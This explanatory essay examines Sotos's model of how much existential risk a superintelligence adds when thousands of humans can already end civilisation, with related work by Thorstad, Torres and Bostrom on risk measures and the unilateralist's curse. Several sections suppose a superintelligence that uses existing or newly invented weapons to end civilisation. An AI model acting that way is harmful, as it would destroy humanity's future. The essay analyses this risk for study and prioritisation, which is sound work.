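# How much existential risk one more capable actor adds when many can already end civilisation

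## The question and where it comes from

Research on existential risk concerns events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most of it is about how likely a particular threat, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, is to do this. A narrower question is how much one more threat adds to the total risk when others just as grave already exist. The answer affects how societies should divide money and attention among dangers.

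Suppose that 3,000 people each have the knowledge, equipment and money to release a microbe that would end civilisation, without anyone else's help. If a 3,001st person acquires the same means, how much worse does the world become? One might reply that it becomes hardly any worse, because it was already in deep trouble. One might also reply that the newcomer is a serious threat, because they are exactly as dangerous as each of the others, including the first. Both replies can be true, because the first measures how much the newcomer adds to the total risk and the second measures how dangerous the newcomer is individually.

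In 2021 the physician John Sotos considered the case where the additional actor is a superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond humans in practically every field. He argued that the risk it adds is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of humans who can already end civilisation, so it might add very little.

### A count and a probability

The reasoning began in astronomy. The Drake equation of 1961 estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy can communicate across interstellar space. One of its terms is how long such a civilisation lasts, which nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude. Cooper (2013) modelled a world in which every inhabitant might release a biological agent that kills about half the population, and found that the population would take 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000. Sotos generalised Cooper's model in *Biotechnology and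 the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017; journal version 2019), using two parameters to cover any technology that can end a civilisation and any number of people who control it.

An actor is any person, group, state or machine that decides for itself and could end civilisation. N is the number of actors (Sotos's early paper uses the term "entities" and the symbol E). Forty technicians who could release a plague only by working together count as one actor, while forty who could each do it alone count as forty.

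An actor counts towards N only if it has what Sotos calls the "full stack", the ability both to make or obtain the weapon and to deliver enough of it. Designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but he still puts N for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. N also depends on defences. If a vaccine against a microbe reaches everyone before an attack can spread, people who can still make the microbe no longer count towards N.

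The other parameter is P, the probability that a given actor ends civilisation in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. Sotos lists greed, hate, ineptitude and equipment that does not fail safely as possible causes. A careful virologist who wishes nobody harm still has a P above zero if she works with a microbe that could end civilisation, because she can make a mistake.

### Being able to and being likely to

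Capability is what an actor could bring about if it tried or made a mistake. It is different from how likely the actor is to try or to make a mistake, and much confusion about "dangerous" people and machines comes from conflating the two.

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, illustrated the difference with two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could annihilate the species, but its inhabitants are peaceful and compassionate. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warmongers. Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, even though X would seem more dangerous to someone who counted only the technologies. In the terms used here, X has the greater capability and Y the higher P. World X is still not perfectly safe, because its inhabitants can have accidents. Torres thought that far more agents might cause an existential catastrophe by error than would cause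 one on purpose.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) later discussed this approach alongside Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom", which is about a different question, who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. The most responsible actor need not be the one who most wanted the catastrophe. P measures only how probable the outcome is and doesn't assign blame for it.

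The distinction matters now because AI may change capability without changing motive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made this point in a January 2026 warning excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that most individual bad actors are disturbed, unpredictable people, and that the unskilled among them might have gained the most from AI that makes mass killing easier. Such a person is not an actor in the sense used here while he lacks the skill to do what he wishes. If AI gives him that skill, N rises by one, and his P would presumably be far higher than the virologist's.

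### Measuring what the newcomer adds

Go back to the 3,000 people and give each of them a P of one in a million. That number is purely for illustration.

The hazard rate is the risk of catastrophe per year, given that civilisation has survived so far. When P is small, the hazard rate is about N times P, which here is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 per cent a year. The median lifetime is the number of years after which the chance that a catastrophe has happened reaches 50 per cent, about 231 years with these figures. Sotos calls it LD50, for "lethal duration 50", adapting the pharmacological term for the dose that kills half of those who receive it.

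Marginal risk is the difference that one more actor makes to a stated measure of risk, given the actors already there. The size of that difference depends heavily on the measure. When the 3,001st person arrives, the hazard rate rises from about 3,000 in a million to about 3,001 in a million, nearly the same increase as the first person caused. The chance of catastrophe within a century rises by roughly 0.007 of a percentage point, from about 26 per cent. The median lifetime falls by about four weeks. If there had been only two actors before, each with the same tiny P, a third would have cut the median lifetime from about 347,000 years to about 231,000.

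The person who said the newcomer hardly matters can point to the four weeks, the person who said the newcomer is as dangerous as anyone can point to the extra one in a million per year, and both have the arithmetic right. Sotos's claim about superintelligence uses the median lifetime, so a reader thinking of yearly risk will take it to be much stronger than it is.

### Which ending

"Ending civilisation" also needs a definition, because it can refer to outcomes of very different severity. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. An existential catastrophe is the occurrence of either outcome.

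Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would be too narrow, as Greaves (2023) explained in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. One of her examples is a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. Humanity survives but loses most of what it might have achieved. The example depends on the collapse being permanent. Bostrom observed that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why recovery would fail.

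A collapse followed by recovery, however terrible, is therefore not an existential catastrophe. How much this distinction matters depends on one's values. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second destroys the whole future.

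Sotos's 2021 argument uses a looser endpoint, the collapse of civilisation. The astronomical version uses one that is looser still, the loss of the ability to communicate between the stars, which could happen without mass death if an attack on a society's infrastructure caused enough chaos. Sotos allows other endpoints, including extinction, provided that the modeller uses the same one throughout.

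That proviso is stricter than it looks, because changing the endpoint changes both parameters. Fewer actors are able to kill everyone than to bring down an industrial economy, and fewer would want to. As Torres noted, someone who sets out to cause extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else dead, whereas someone who hates modern industry doesn't have to meet either condition. If 3,000 people can cause a collapse and the newcomer can cause extinction, the newcomer should not be counted as the 3,001st such actor, because it may be the first able to cause extinction.

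### How a superintelligence becomes one more actor

Sotos (2021) divides every man-made existential threat into a central system that decides and peripheral systems, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology, that carry out the decision. In this scheme, a superintelligence is only a central system, so it poses no threat if it has no connection to the outside world, however clever or hostile it may be. Sotos calls a disconnected machine "de-efferented", after the medical term for a brain cut off from the nerves that carry its commands to the body. A connected superintelligence could do harm only through the peripheral systems within its reach.

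Torres had made much the same distinction between agents and tools five years earlier, classing superintelligence as an agent, alongside terrorists and rogue states. Destruction requires both an agent and a tool, so a superintelligence without tools poses no direct threat.

Humans already control peripheral systems that could end civilisation. A superintelligence that gained access to one would be another fallible decision-maker alongside the people who have access now, making it actor number N + 1. At first, its arrival would therefore only add to a risk that humans had already created. Sotos had allowed in the earlier paper that machine intelligences with the means to end civilisation could be counted among the actors.

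The qualification "at first" matters because Sotos's claim concerns the initial effects of a superintelligence. Torres imagined a world full of "doomsday buttons" and remarked that a superintelligence could press an existing one or create its own. A machine that invents a new peripheral system does more than add one to the number of actors who can already end civilisation, and it may hold a weapon that nobody has thought to prepare for. The division into central and peripheral systems does not settle how long the initial period would last.

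### Savants, and where the money should go

Humans operate peripheral systems with the help of software. In Sotos's account, today's central systems combine people with what he calls savant software, programs that outperform humans in one or a few domains but have no general intelligence. He considers these programs the more pressing danger. Designing a harmful microbe is essentially a search through an enormous number of possible genomes, almost all of them useless to an attacker, and the size of that search is largely what protects humanity. Savant software narrows such searches. The same programs help to find medicines, so the pressure to improve them is very strong. As they improve, more people can do what only experts could do before, and N grows.

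The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant" in a similar sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, report that her savant systems are superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere. They reject the idea that AI advances along a single scale from narrow competence through human level to superintelligence, and expect an uneven mixture of brilliance and blunders instead. If they are right, it will be hard to separate savants from superintelligences. A system might be hopeless at some ordinary tasks and still decide for itself well enough, in the fields that matter, to count as an actor. Sotos's scheme depends on this distinction, because a savant raises N by equipping many people, while a superintelligence raises it by one.

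He concludes that humanity, with limited resources for a long list of threats, should spend them first on dangerous peripheral systems and on savant software. Better defences against microbes would reduce N. Social arrangements that make people less likely to use or mishandle such weapons would reduce P, though he expects these to be harder to build. He considers concern about superintelligence "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous".

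He says that advances in computer science on the way to superintelligence could reduce the threat from superintelligence, because they would first make biotechnology more dangerous and so leave less risk for the machine to add. This follows from his premises as a claim about marginal risk, but the total risk has gone up. The superintelligence's share of it has fallen because humans have become more likely to end civilisation first. That share might matter to someone deciding where the next pound spent on prevention would do most good, but whether to build the superintelligence is a different question.

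The argument requires a count of the actors. Nobody has one for biotechnology, so Sotos uses the number of scientists who publish on genetic techniques as a proxy. It also requires a probability for an event that has never happened. The actors must be independent, so that one actor's actions or mistakes don't affect what the others do. They must also be equal, in that each has the same P and any of them succeeds completely once it acts. That is a strange assumption to make about both a superintelligence and a hobbyist with a gene synthesiser. Sotos pointed out that if a single actor is certain to use its weapon, the median lifetime falls to zero, regardless of how many others there are or how well they behave.

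## The model of equal and independent actors

Sotos's claim about superintelligence depends on a short formula in N and P, which he derived in his astronomical paper and used again in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021).

### From survival to a median lifetime

With a single actor, civilisation gets through a given year with probability 1 − P. With N actors, civilisation gets through only if every one of them neither attacks nor blunders. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance for one year is (1 − P) multiplied by itself N times. Surviving y years takes the same luck y times over:

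chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(Ny)

The exponent counts actor-years of exposure. In this model 3,000 actors for one year are exactly as dangerous as one actor for 3,000 years.

To find the median lifetime, set the chance of survival to one half and solve for y:

median lifetime = ln 0.5 / (N ln(1 − P))

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, with an error of about 5 per cent at P = 0.1 and less for smaller P. The median lifetime is therefore about 0.7/(NP), where 0.7 approximates ln 2. The mean lifetime is longer, about 1/(NP), because a few civilisations last a very long time.

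Now let one more actor arrive. The new median is ln 2/((N + 1)P), and subtracting it from the old one gives the loss:

median lifetime lost = ln 2 / (N(N + 1)P)

For large N, N(N + 1) is almost N², which gives the inverse square in Sotos's claim. Doubling the number of existing actors therefore cuts the newcomer's effect to about a quarter.

In his worked example, the 3,000 people with a P of one in a million are molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation (he thinks the true P is probably higher). The median time to collapse is 231 years, and adding one more biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists the median is 23 years and one more shortens it by less than 7 hours, a hundredth of the effect with ten times as many biologists. If a superintelligence has the same P as the biologists, adding it also shortens the median by 28 days or less than 7 hours, depending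 on how many biologists there are.

The risk in this model does not change as a civilisation ages, so one that has already survived the median of 231 years has even odds of surviving another 231. With 3,000 actors, the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 per cent in a little over three years and 5 per cent in about 17. Sotos recommends comparing such early dates with the time it would take to develop a defence. One more actor shortens the median by 28 days, but this does not mean that civilisation would end 28 days sooner.

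### What the formula takes for granted

The model holds N and P constant, which Sotos admits is unlikely in a real civilisation. It also assumes that the first actor to trigger its weapon always ends civilisation, and the model stops there.

That last assumption is less restrictive than it looks. If only one attempt in ten would succeed, the formula still works with P a tenth as large. But the formula leaves out the aftermath of a failed attempt. A near miss might frighten governments into building defences, which would lower N, or imitators might learn from it what to try next.

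The assumption that actors are independent matters more than the assumption that they share the same P, because multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong result if one common flaw can set off many actors at once. Sotos has a method for converting some unequal actors into equal ones, though it has its own limits.

Another problem is that nobody knows P. Sotos says that replacing his single value with a spread of values around the same mean would only shorten the predicted lifetime, so his figures are a best case. This is true if the spread describes differences between actors, but not if all the actors share one P and the spread describes our uncertainty about it. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in a million. The mean is still one in a million, but with 3,000 actors the median lifetime rises from 231 years to about 255. This is because civilisation survives for long periods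 mostly in the cases where P is low, and averaging P beforehand hides those cases.

### How the newcomer's effect depends on the measure

The inverse square describes lost median lifetime, which Sotos treats as *the* existential risk attributable to the superintelligence.

The added hazard, by contrast, stays at P however many others there are.

The added chance of catastrophe within a fixed period of T years falls between these two. It equals the probability that the newcomer triggers a catastrophe within T years multiplied by the probability that none of the others does. For small P, this is about PT × e^(−NPT). Only the second factor depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows, but slowly at first.

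| Measure | 1 actor already there | 3,000 already there | 30,000 already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard before the newcomer, per year | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 3% |
| **Added hazard, per year** | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of catastrophe within 100 years, before the newcomer | 0.01% | 26% | 95% |
| **Added chance within 100 years** | 1 in 10,000 | 7.4 in 100,000 | 5 in a million |
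| Median lifetime before the newcomer | 693,000 years | 231 years | 23 years |
| **Median lifetime lost** | 347,000 years | 28 days | under 7 hours |
| **Share of median lifetime lost, 1/(N + 1)** | 1/2 | 1/3,001 | 1/30,001 |

*Own arithmetic from the formulas above, with P at one in a million a year. Sotos gives the same medians and losses for 3,000 and 30,000 actors.*

Between the first column and the second, the lost lifetime falls by a factor of about 4.5 million, while the added chance of catastrophe within a century falls by about a quarter. The contrast is even clearer with smaller groups. A newcomer shortens the median lifetime by about 6,300 years when it joins 10 existing actors and by about 69 years when it joins 100, yet it adds about 1 in 10,000 to the risk over the century in both cases.

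This is because expected lifetime is the reciprocal of hazard, just as journey time is the reciprocal of speed. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 1 to 2 kilometres an hour saves 50 hours, while speeding up from 100 to 101 saves about 36 seconds. Similarly, a world with 30,000 actors already has such a short expected lifetime that one more actor can shorten it only slightly.

The added hazard seems the right measure for anyone responsible for a single actor, such as a regulator inspecting one laboratory. It measures what that laboratory contributes this year, and it lets the regulator compare the cost of reducing P there with the cost of reducing it elsewhere. It is also the natural measure for anyone mainly concerned with people alive now. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, one chance in a million a year amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year, and this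 figure is nearly the same whether the newcomer is the second actor or the 30,001st.

A fixed period suits a plan with a deadline, such as a government's plan to survive the 20 years until it expects to have a universal vaccine system.

Lost lifetime is a suitable measure for someone who values every future year equally and expects all the present dangers to last indefinitely. A calculation with the same structure appears in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), which re-examines an earlier estimate for a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity programme that would permanently cut biological risk by 1 per cent. The earlier estimate had ignored every other way humanity might end. If r is the total risk per century and b the biological part of it, the programme adds future life in proportion to 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)). The total risk appears twice in the denominator,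 as N does in Sotos's formula.

With a biological risk of 0.5 per cent a century, the programme costs about 50 cents per year of life saved if total risk is 1 per cent a century, and about 200 dollars if total risk is 20 per cent. A total risk 20 times higher therefore makes each year of life saved cost about 400 times more. In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues more generally that people who believe humanity faces high risk should usually see less value in reducing it.

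Much depends on how long the change lasts. Thorstad found that if the programme lowers biological risk for one century only, its benefit is proportional to 0.01b/r, so it is divided by the total risk r only once. Similarly, a newcomer who is dangerous for a single year and then retires has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation, whose remaining lifetime averages 1/(NP) years. The expected loss is therefore 1/N years, or about three hours when N is 3,000, and is inversely proportional to N rather than to N squared.

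It also matters whether the other actors stay dangerous. Some philosophers hold what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. If the 3,000 actors and the newcomer all lose their power after 50 years, and civilisation, if it has survived, then lasts another million years, the newcomer adds about 4.3 in 100,000 to the chance of losing those million years, an expected loss of about 43 years. If the 3,000 instead stay dangerous for ever, the newcomer reduces civilisation's mean lifetime by about 41 days. Thorstad thinks there are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. But anyone who accepts it can't dismiss the newcomer on the grounds that many others are already dangerous, because those others will soon stop being dangerous and the future at stake is enormous.

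### The ceiling effect

Sotos has a second argument that the newcomer matters little, separate from the inverse square. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if 3,000 unrestrained molecular biologists already create a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even a murderous superintelligence can add at most 1 percentage point over that period. This ceiling effect limits every newcomer, including one that is certain to act.

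The example requires a much more dangerous world than the one Sotos used for the 28 days. For 3,000 actors to reach 99 per cent in 20 years, each must have a P of about 1 in 13,000. At one in a million, they reach only about 6 per cent, and a superintelligence certain to act within those 20 years would raise the risk from 6 per cent to 100. The ceiling does limit how much risk a superintelligence can add, but it supports the conclusion only if humans have already made catastrophe nearly certain within the chosen period. Sotos illustrates the idea with a curve of human-caused risk that is already very high when the superintelligence appears, and he acknowledges that nobody knows the shape of the actual curve.

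The choice of period can also produce a ceiling where there seemed to be none. With 3,000 actors at one in a million a year, the newcomer's added chance is greatest over a period of about 333 years, at roughly 1.2 in 10,000. Over 10,000 years it is practically zero, because the others would almost certainly have ended civilisation by then. Any actor looks harmless over a long enough period. The newcomer can still bring the catastrophe forward, but a measure that only records whether it happens within the period does not capture this.

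Thorstad's objection to cumulative risk also applies here. He argues that people alive today can change the risk in their own century, and perhaps in nearby centuries, but that cumulative risk over very long periods is mostly outside their control. The period used to evaluate a decision should be one that the decision can affect.

### Removing actors

The same reasoning that makes one more actor seem unimportant also makes removing one seem useless. Disarming one of 3,000 actors raises the median lifetime by the same 28 days, whereas disarming one of two raises it by 347,000 years.

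Each actor removed therefore adds more to the median lifetime than the one before. Removing 1,500 of the 3,000 actors doubles the median from 231 years to 462. Removing another 750 doubles it again, to 924, adding twice as many years with half as many removals. A programme judged by years gained per actor removed would look like a failure in its early stages, and might be abandoned before it reached the stages with larger gains.

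The returns are flatter on the other two measures. Each removal lowers the hazard by one in a million a year. Removing the last actor adds about 35 per cent more to the chance of surviving a century than removing the first of 3,000, and 20 times as much as removing the first of 30,000. The advice to persevere is sound on all three measures, but the very large gains from the last removals appear only when measuring lifetime.

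Sotos also suggests looking for actors to remove in whichever technology has the most of them, because its N is close to the total N across every technology that can end civilisation. He thinks this is probably biotechnology. The arithmetic is correct, but taken literally it implies that with 3,000 biologists and two leaders of nuclear powers, all with the same P, abolishing nuclear weapons would lengthen the median lifetime by only about 56 days. Few people would accept that, presumably because they don't believe the leader of a nuclear power and a molecular biologist have the same P. Sotos himself wants the work of containing nuclear weapons to continue unabated.

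People seem to find this kind of multiplication difficult. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how participants divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. The goal was to survive all of them, so the overall chance of success was the product of the separate chances of survival. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

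An example from the study shows why judging options one at a time is a mistake. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent. Raising the second to 80 per cent looks like a bigger improvement but gives only 3.2 per cent. The study suggests showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of listing the options separately. This would also help with disarmament, because the value of removing 1,500 actors is hard to see from the value of removing one.

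The effect is much weaker when risks are low. Elga, discussing the study online, agreed that it is modest when each chance of survival is above 90 per cent. If the chances are 90 and 99 per cent, raising the first slightly does only about 10 per cent more good than raising the second by the same amount. In that range, simply adding up the reductions in risk is nearly accurate, which is also why the ceiling effect barely matters.

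### When the number of actors grows

A constant N simplifies the mathematics, but Sotos worries mainly that N is rising. The earlier paper therefore includes a version in which N grows by a fixed percentage each year.

If N grows continuously at a rate g, exposure after y years is no longer Ny but N(e^(gy) − 1)/g. Setting the two exposures equal converts the old median into a new one:

median with growth = ln(1 + g × median without growth) / g

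A median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of actors, N, grows by 1 per cent a year. For the 3,000 biologists, the same formula reduces the median from 231 years to about 120 with 1 per cent growth and about 86 with 2 per cent. Sotos warns against using the formula for long periods, since exponential growth soon produces absurdly large numbers of actors, and suggests linear growth as an alternative.

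If N grows at 1 per cent a year from 3,000, the new arrivals together take 111 years off the median, although each would take off less than a month if it came alone. About 30 arrive in the first year. Growth also makes a single extra actor look less important. One present from the start takes about four days off the median, instead of 28 without growth, because later arrivals increasingly outnumber it. A government that examined each arrival separately and found it negligible would therefore never find a reason to stop the growth.

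The alternative to limiting N is to lower P, which must fall in proportion as N rises. A median lifetime of 1,000 years requires NP to be no more than about 7 in 10,000. Two actors could meet that limit with a P of about 1 in 2,900 each, while 3,000 actors would each need a P of no more than about 1 in 4.3 million. Sotos also imagines a million hospital workers who routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. Just to keep the risk over ten years below 1 per cent, each would need a P under one in a billion, which he suspects human nature may not allow.

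### When the actors mean well

The probability that at least one of many actors does something also appears in a theory about well-meaning actors. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined 20 nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Each decides for itself whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

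In their model, an initiative has some true value to the common good, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, each agent has some probability p of wrongly thinking it positive. The probability that at least one of N agents acts is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the formula for the chance of catastrophe in one year of Sotos's model, with p, the chance of misjudgement, in place of P. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four agents, about 58 per cent with five, and about 97 per cent with 20, the number in the aerosol example.

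No agent in the model is selfish or makes biased estimates, but the group still acts too often because the outcome depends on its most optimistic member, not its average opinion. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. One of their real examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 and reportedly expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

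Conscientious people can add to P through the curse as well as through laboratory accidents. The curse can also raise N. In another of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most want to keep it secret, but one thinks publication would help people develop defences and mentions it at a conference. He may have increased the number of people who could end civilisation.

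The ceiling effect appears quickly here because p is so large. The first agent adds 16 percentage points to the chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead, the fifth adds about 8, and the twenty-first adds half a point.

The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which agents acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One way is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. Another is for each agent to ask what the initiative would be worth if their own estimate were the highest in the group, as a careful bidder does in an auction. If the true value and the errors each have a standard deviation of one, an agent following this rule acts only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. A third way is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion,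 for example by accepting a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on safety rules at a conference the following year.

These measures lower p without taking away anyone's capability, which makes them an unusual addition to Sotos's options. They depend on agents recognising the situation and often on their knowing roughly how many others are in it, and they do not reduce the risk from anyone who wants to cause harm.

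*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the curse depends on agents naively following their own judgement. A rational agent would notice that its choice matters only if everyone else has held back, and would treat their restraint as evidence against acting. In the essay's main example, 15 scientists each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a paper would be harmful. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody publishes a harmful paper about 99 per cent of the time. Under the essay's equations for rational scientists, they sometimes hold back even when they favour publication. That reduces the figure to about 43 per cent, but they also fail to publish a beneficial paper about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The essay doesn't dispute the original result, and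 Bostrom and colleagues had discussed the same kind of reasoning, though they doubted that real people would often manage it.

Another objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this against them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when a vote among the people with access would probably have kept them secret. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a better balance. Neither reply shows that conformity would have done better overall. But history is a poor guide to actions that could end civilisation, because everyone who has looked back on a maverick's mistake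 belongs to a civilisation that survived it.

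## When actors are not equally capable

Sotos assumes that all actors have the same probability P of setting off a catastrophe and that they succeed completely once they act. Both assumptions might fail for a superintelligence. It might be far more likely than a molecular biologist to set off a catastrophe, and it might be able to cause catastrophes that no biologist could. Sotos's answer to the first difference is mathematically sound, but it doesn't cover the second.

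### Counting one actor as many

The answer is to count a more dangerous actor more than once. In an appendix, Sotos sorts the actors into groups that share a value of P, and multiplies together everyone's chance of getting through a year without causing a catastrophe. Because ln(1 − P) is nearly −P when P is small, the logarithm of that product is nearly minus the sum of all the P values. The median lifetime therefore depends only on the sum:

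median lifetime ≈ ln 2 / (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …)

An actor with k times the usual P adds as much to the sum as k ordinary actors, so it counts as k actors. Three actors who each have six times the usual P count as 18, which makes N 15 higher than if they were counted as three.

The simple conversion is an approximation that stays accurate as long as no P exceeds about 0.1. For any P below 1, dividing ln(1 − P) for the unusual actor by ln(1 − P) for an ordinary one gives exactly how many ordinary actors the unusual one equals. One of Sotos's examples goes over the 0.1 limit. He imagines 2,755 people and families rich enough to pay for a civilisation-ending plague, each with a P of one in a million, which gives a median lifetime of 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15 per cent chance, the median falls to 4.2 years. The simple conversion counts that person as 150,000 ordinary actors and gives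 a median of about 4.5 years. The exact count is about 162,500, which gives the correct median of 4.2 years.

The conversion can also quantify the contrast in Torres (2016), *Who would destroy the world?*, between a peaceful world with many weapons and a warlike world with only one. Almost everyone in the peaceful world has access to a weapon, but only a quarter of people in the warlike world do. If the two populations are the same size, the warlike world is riskier when its people's P is more than about four times that of the peaceful people. Torres describes the warlike population as psychopaths, so a gap that large would not be surprising. The variety of weapons in the peaceful world affects the sum only if it changes somebody's P.

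For a newcomer, the sum leads to a general rule:

share of median lifetime lost = newcomer's hazard / (existing hazard + newcomer's hazard)

This is 1/(N + 1) when every actor has the same P, but the result is very different when the newcomer is more dangerous than the rest.

| Actors already there | Newcomer's P per year | Median before | Median after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 231 years | 28 days less | 0.03% |
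| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 231 years | 224 years | 3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 231 years | 13 years | 94% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 23 years | 8.5 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | 5% | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 22% |

*Own arithmetic. Each actor already there has a P of one in a million a year.*

Sotos discusses the case in the second row. A superintelligence with 100 times a biologist's P is equivalent to biologists 3,001 to 3,100, whose arrival he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". It shortens the median lifetime by about 7.5 years and raises the chance of catastrophe within a century by about 0.7 of a percentage point. The second half of his essay argues that growth in the number of such people is the most urgent danger humanity faces, so on his own account, the fact that a hundred new biologists would not make the news is no evidence that the risk is small.

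The inverse-square rule also fails once the newcomer accounts for a large part of the total risk. If the newcomer's P is 5 per cent, going from 3,000 existing actors to 30,000 reduces the lifetime lost only from about 218 years to about 15, because the newcomer removes most of civilisation's lifetime in both cases.

Counting one actor as thousands can hide how easy that actor might be to remove. In the example of the 2,755 rich people, taking the means away from an ordinary member of the group lengthens the median by about 13 minutes, while taking them away from the one person with a 15 per cent chance lengthens it by about 247 years. The two interventions might take similar resources, if anyone could identify that person. When actors are unequal, the search for actors to remove should also focus on the technology whose actors have the largest total P, rather than the one with the most actors,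 because two erratic national leaders could outweigh several thousand careful scientists.

### A superintelligence worth 50,000 people

Sotos chose the figure of 5 per cent a year himself, for a machine "massively more murderous than humans". He started from a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, in which scholars of existential risk gave a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to those who fear superintelligence, he applied the 5 per cent to each year rather than to the whole 92 years.

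The newcomer would matter even without that generous assumption. Five per cent over 92 years is about 1 in 1,800 a year, and a newcomer with that P would cut the median of the 3,000-actor world by about 36 years. The P of a machine that actually existed should be higher, because the survey figure also allows for the possibility that no superintelligence appears before 2100. But P could also be lower, because killing a billion people might not end civilisation.

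At 5 per cent a year, the median survival time falls from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that this is equivalent to giving 50,000 people the ability to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, and that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely, and would come sooner, than software with the goal of killing everyone.

Suppose he is right and the 50,000 come first. There are then 53,000 actors, and the median is about 13 years. If the murderous machine arrives after them, the median falls by about half, to between six and seven years. A machine as dangerous as 50,000 people deserves as much concern as those people, whom he regards as an emergency. His reply is a good reason to work on the human threat first if it does come first, but the machine's contribution would still not be small.

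The machine adds little risk only if the humans' combined risk is many times larger. For it to shorten civilisation's median lifetime by less than 10 per cent, the existing actors need a combined hazard of at least about 46 per cent a year. That would take about 460,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, or about 4,600 people with a one-in-10,000 chance. Either group alone would leave civilisation with a median lifetime of about 18 months. For the machine to shorten the median by less than 1 per cent, the existing actors alone would have to reduce it to about 50 days.

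Sotos's largest count is 180,000, the number of scientists who had each written at least five articles on genetic techniques over eight years. Even with that many actors, the machine shortens civilisation's median lifespan by about ten months, from just under four years. A higher P would strengthen his case, but P could also be lower. If it were one in 100 million, the median lifespan would be 385 years with the 180,000 scientists alone, and the machine would cut that to 13.

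The reply would work in a world like one Torres describes, where 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance of catastrophe within a decade is then about 99 per cent. Each person has a P of about one in 1,000 a year, so together they pose as much risk as roughly 500,000 of Sotos's biologists, and civilisation's median survival time is about 17 months. Adding the murderous superintelligence would shorten that by only 47 days. Torres added that a kinder population might be no safer from such accidents, because moral character seems unrelated to avoiding mistakes.

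Sotos also argues that software extraordinarily good at biotechnology must exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence must by definition excel in practically every field, including biotechnology. The definition guarantees only that such software arrives no later than the superintelligence. A general system might become good at biology in the same months as everything else, leaving little time for people to use the narrower skill. Its developers might also keep the skill from the public. And someone who designed a microbe with the software's help would still need to make and deliver it, so even a long head start for the software would not by itself produce 50,000 actors.

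### When nobody knows an actor's P

So far each P has been a known number. Sotos's claim that a spread of P values can only shorten civilisation's life holds for known differences between actors, because the graph of ln(1 − P) bends downwards. An actor whose P is above average therefore shortens that life slightly more than an actor whose P is the same amount below average lengthens it.

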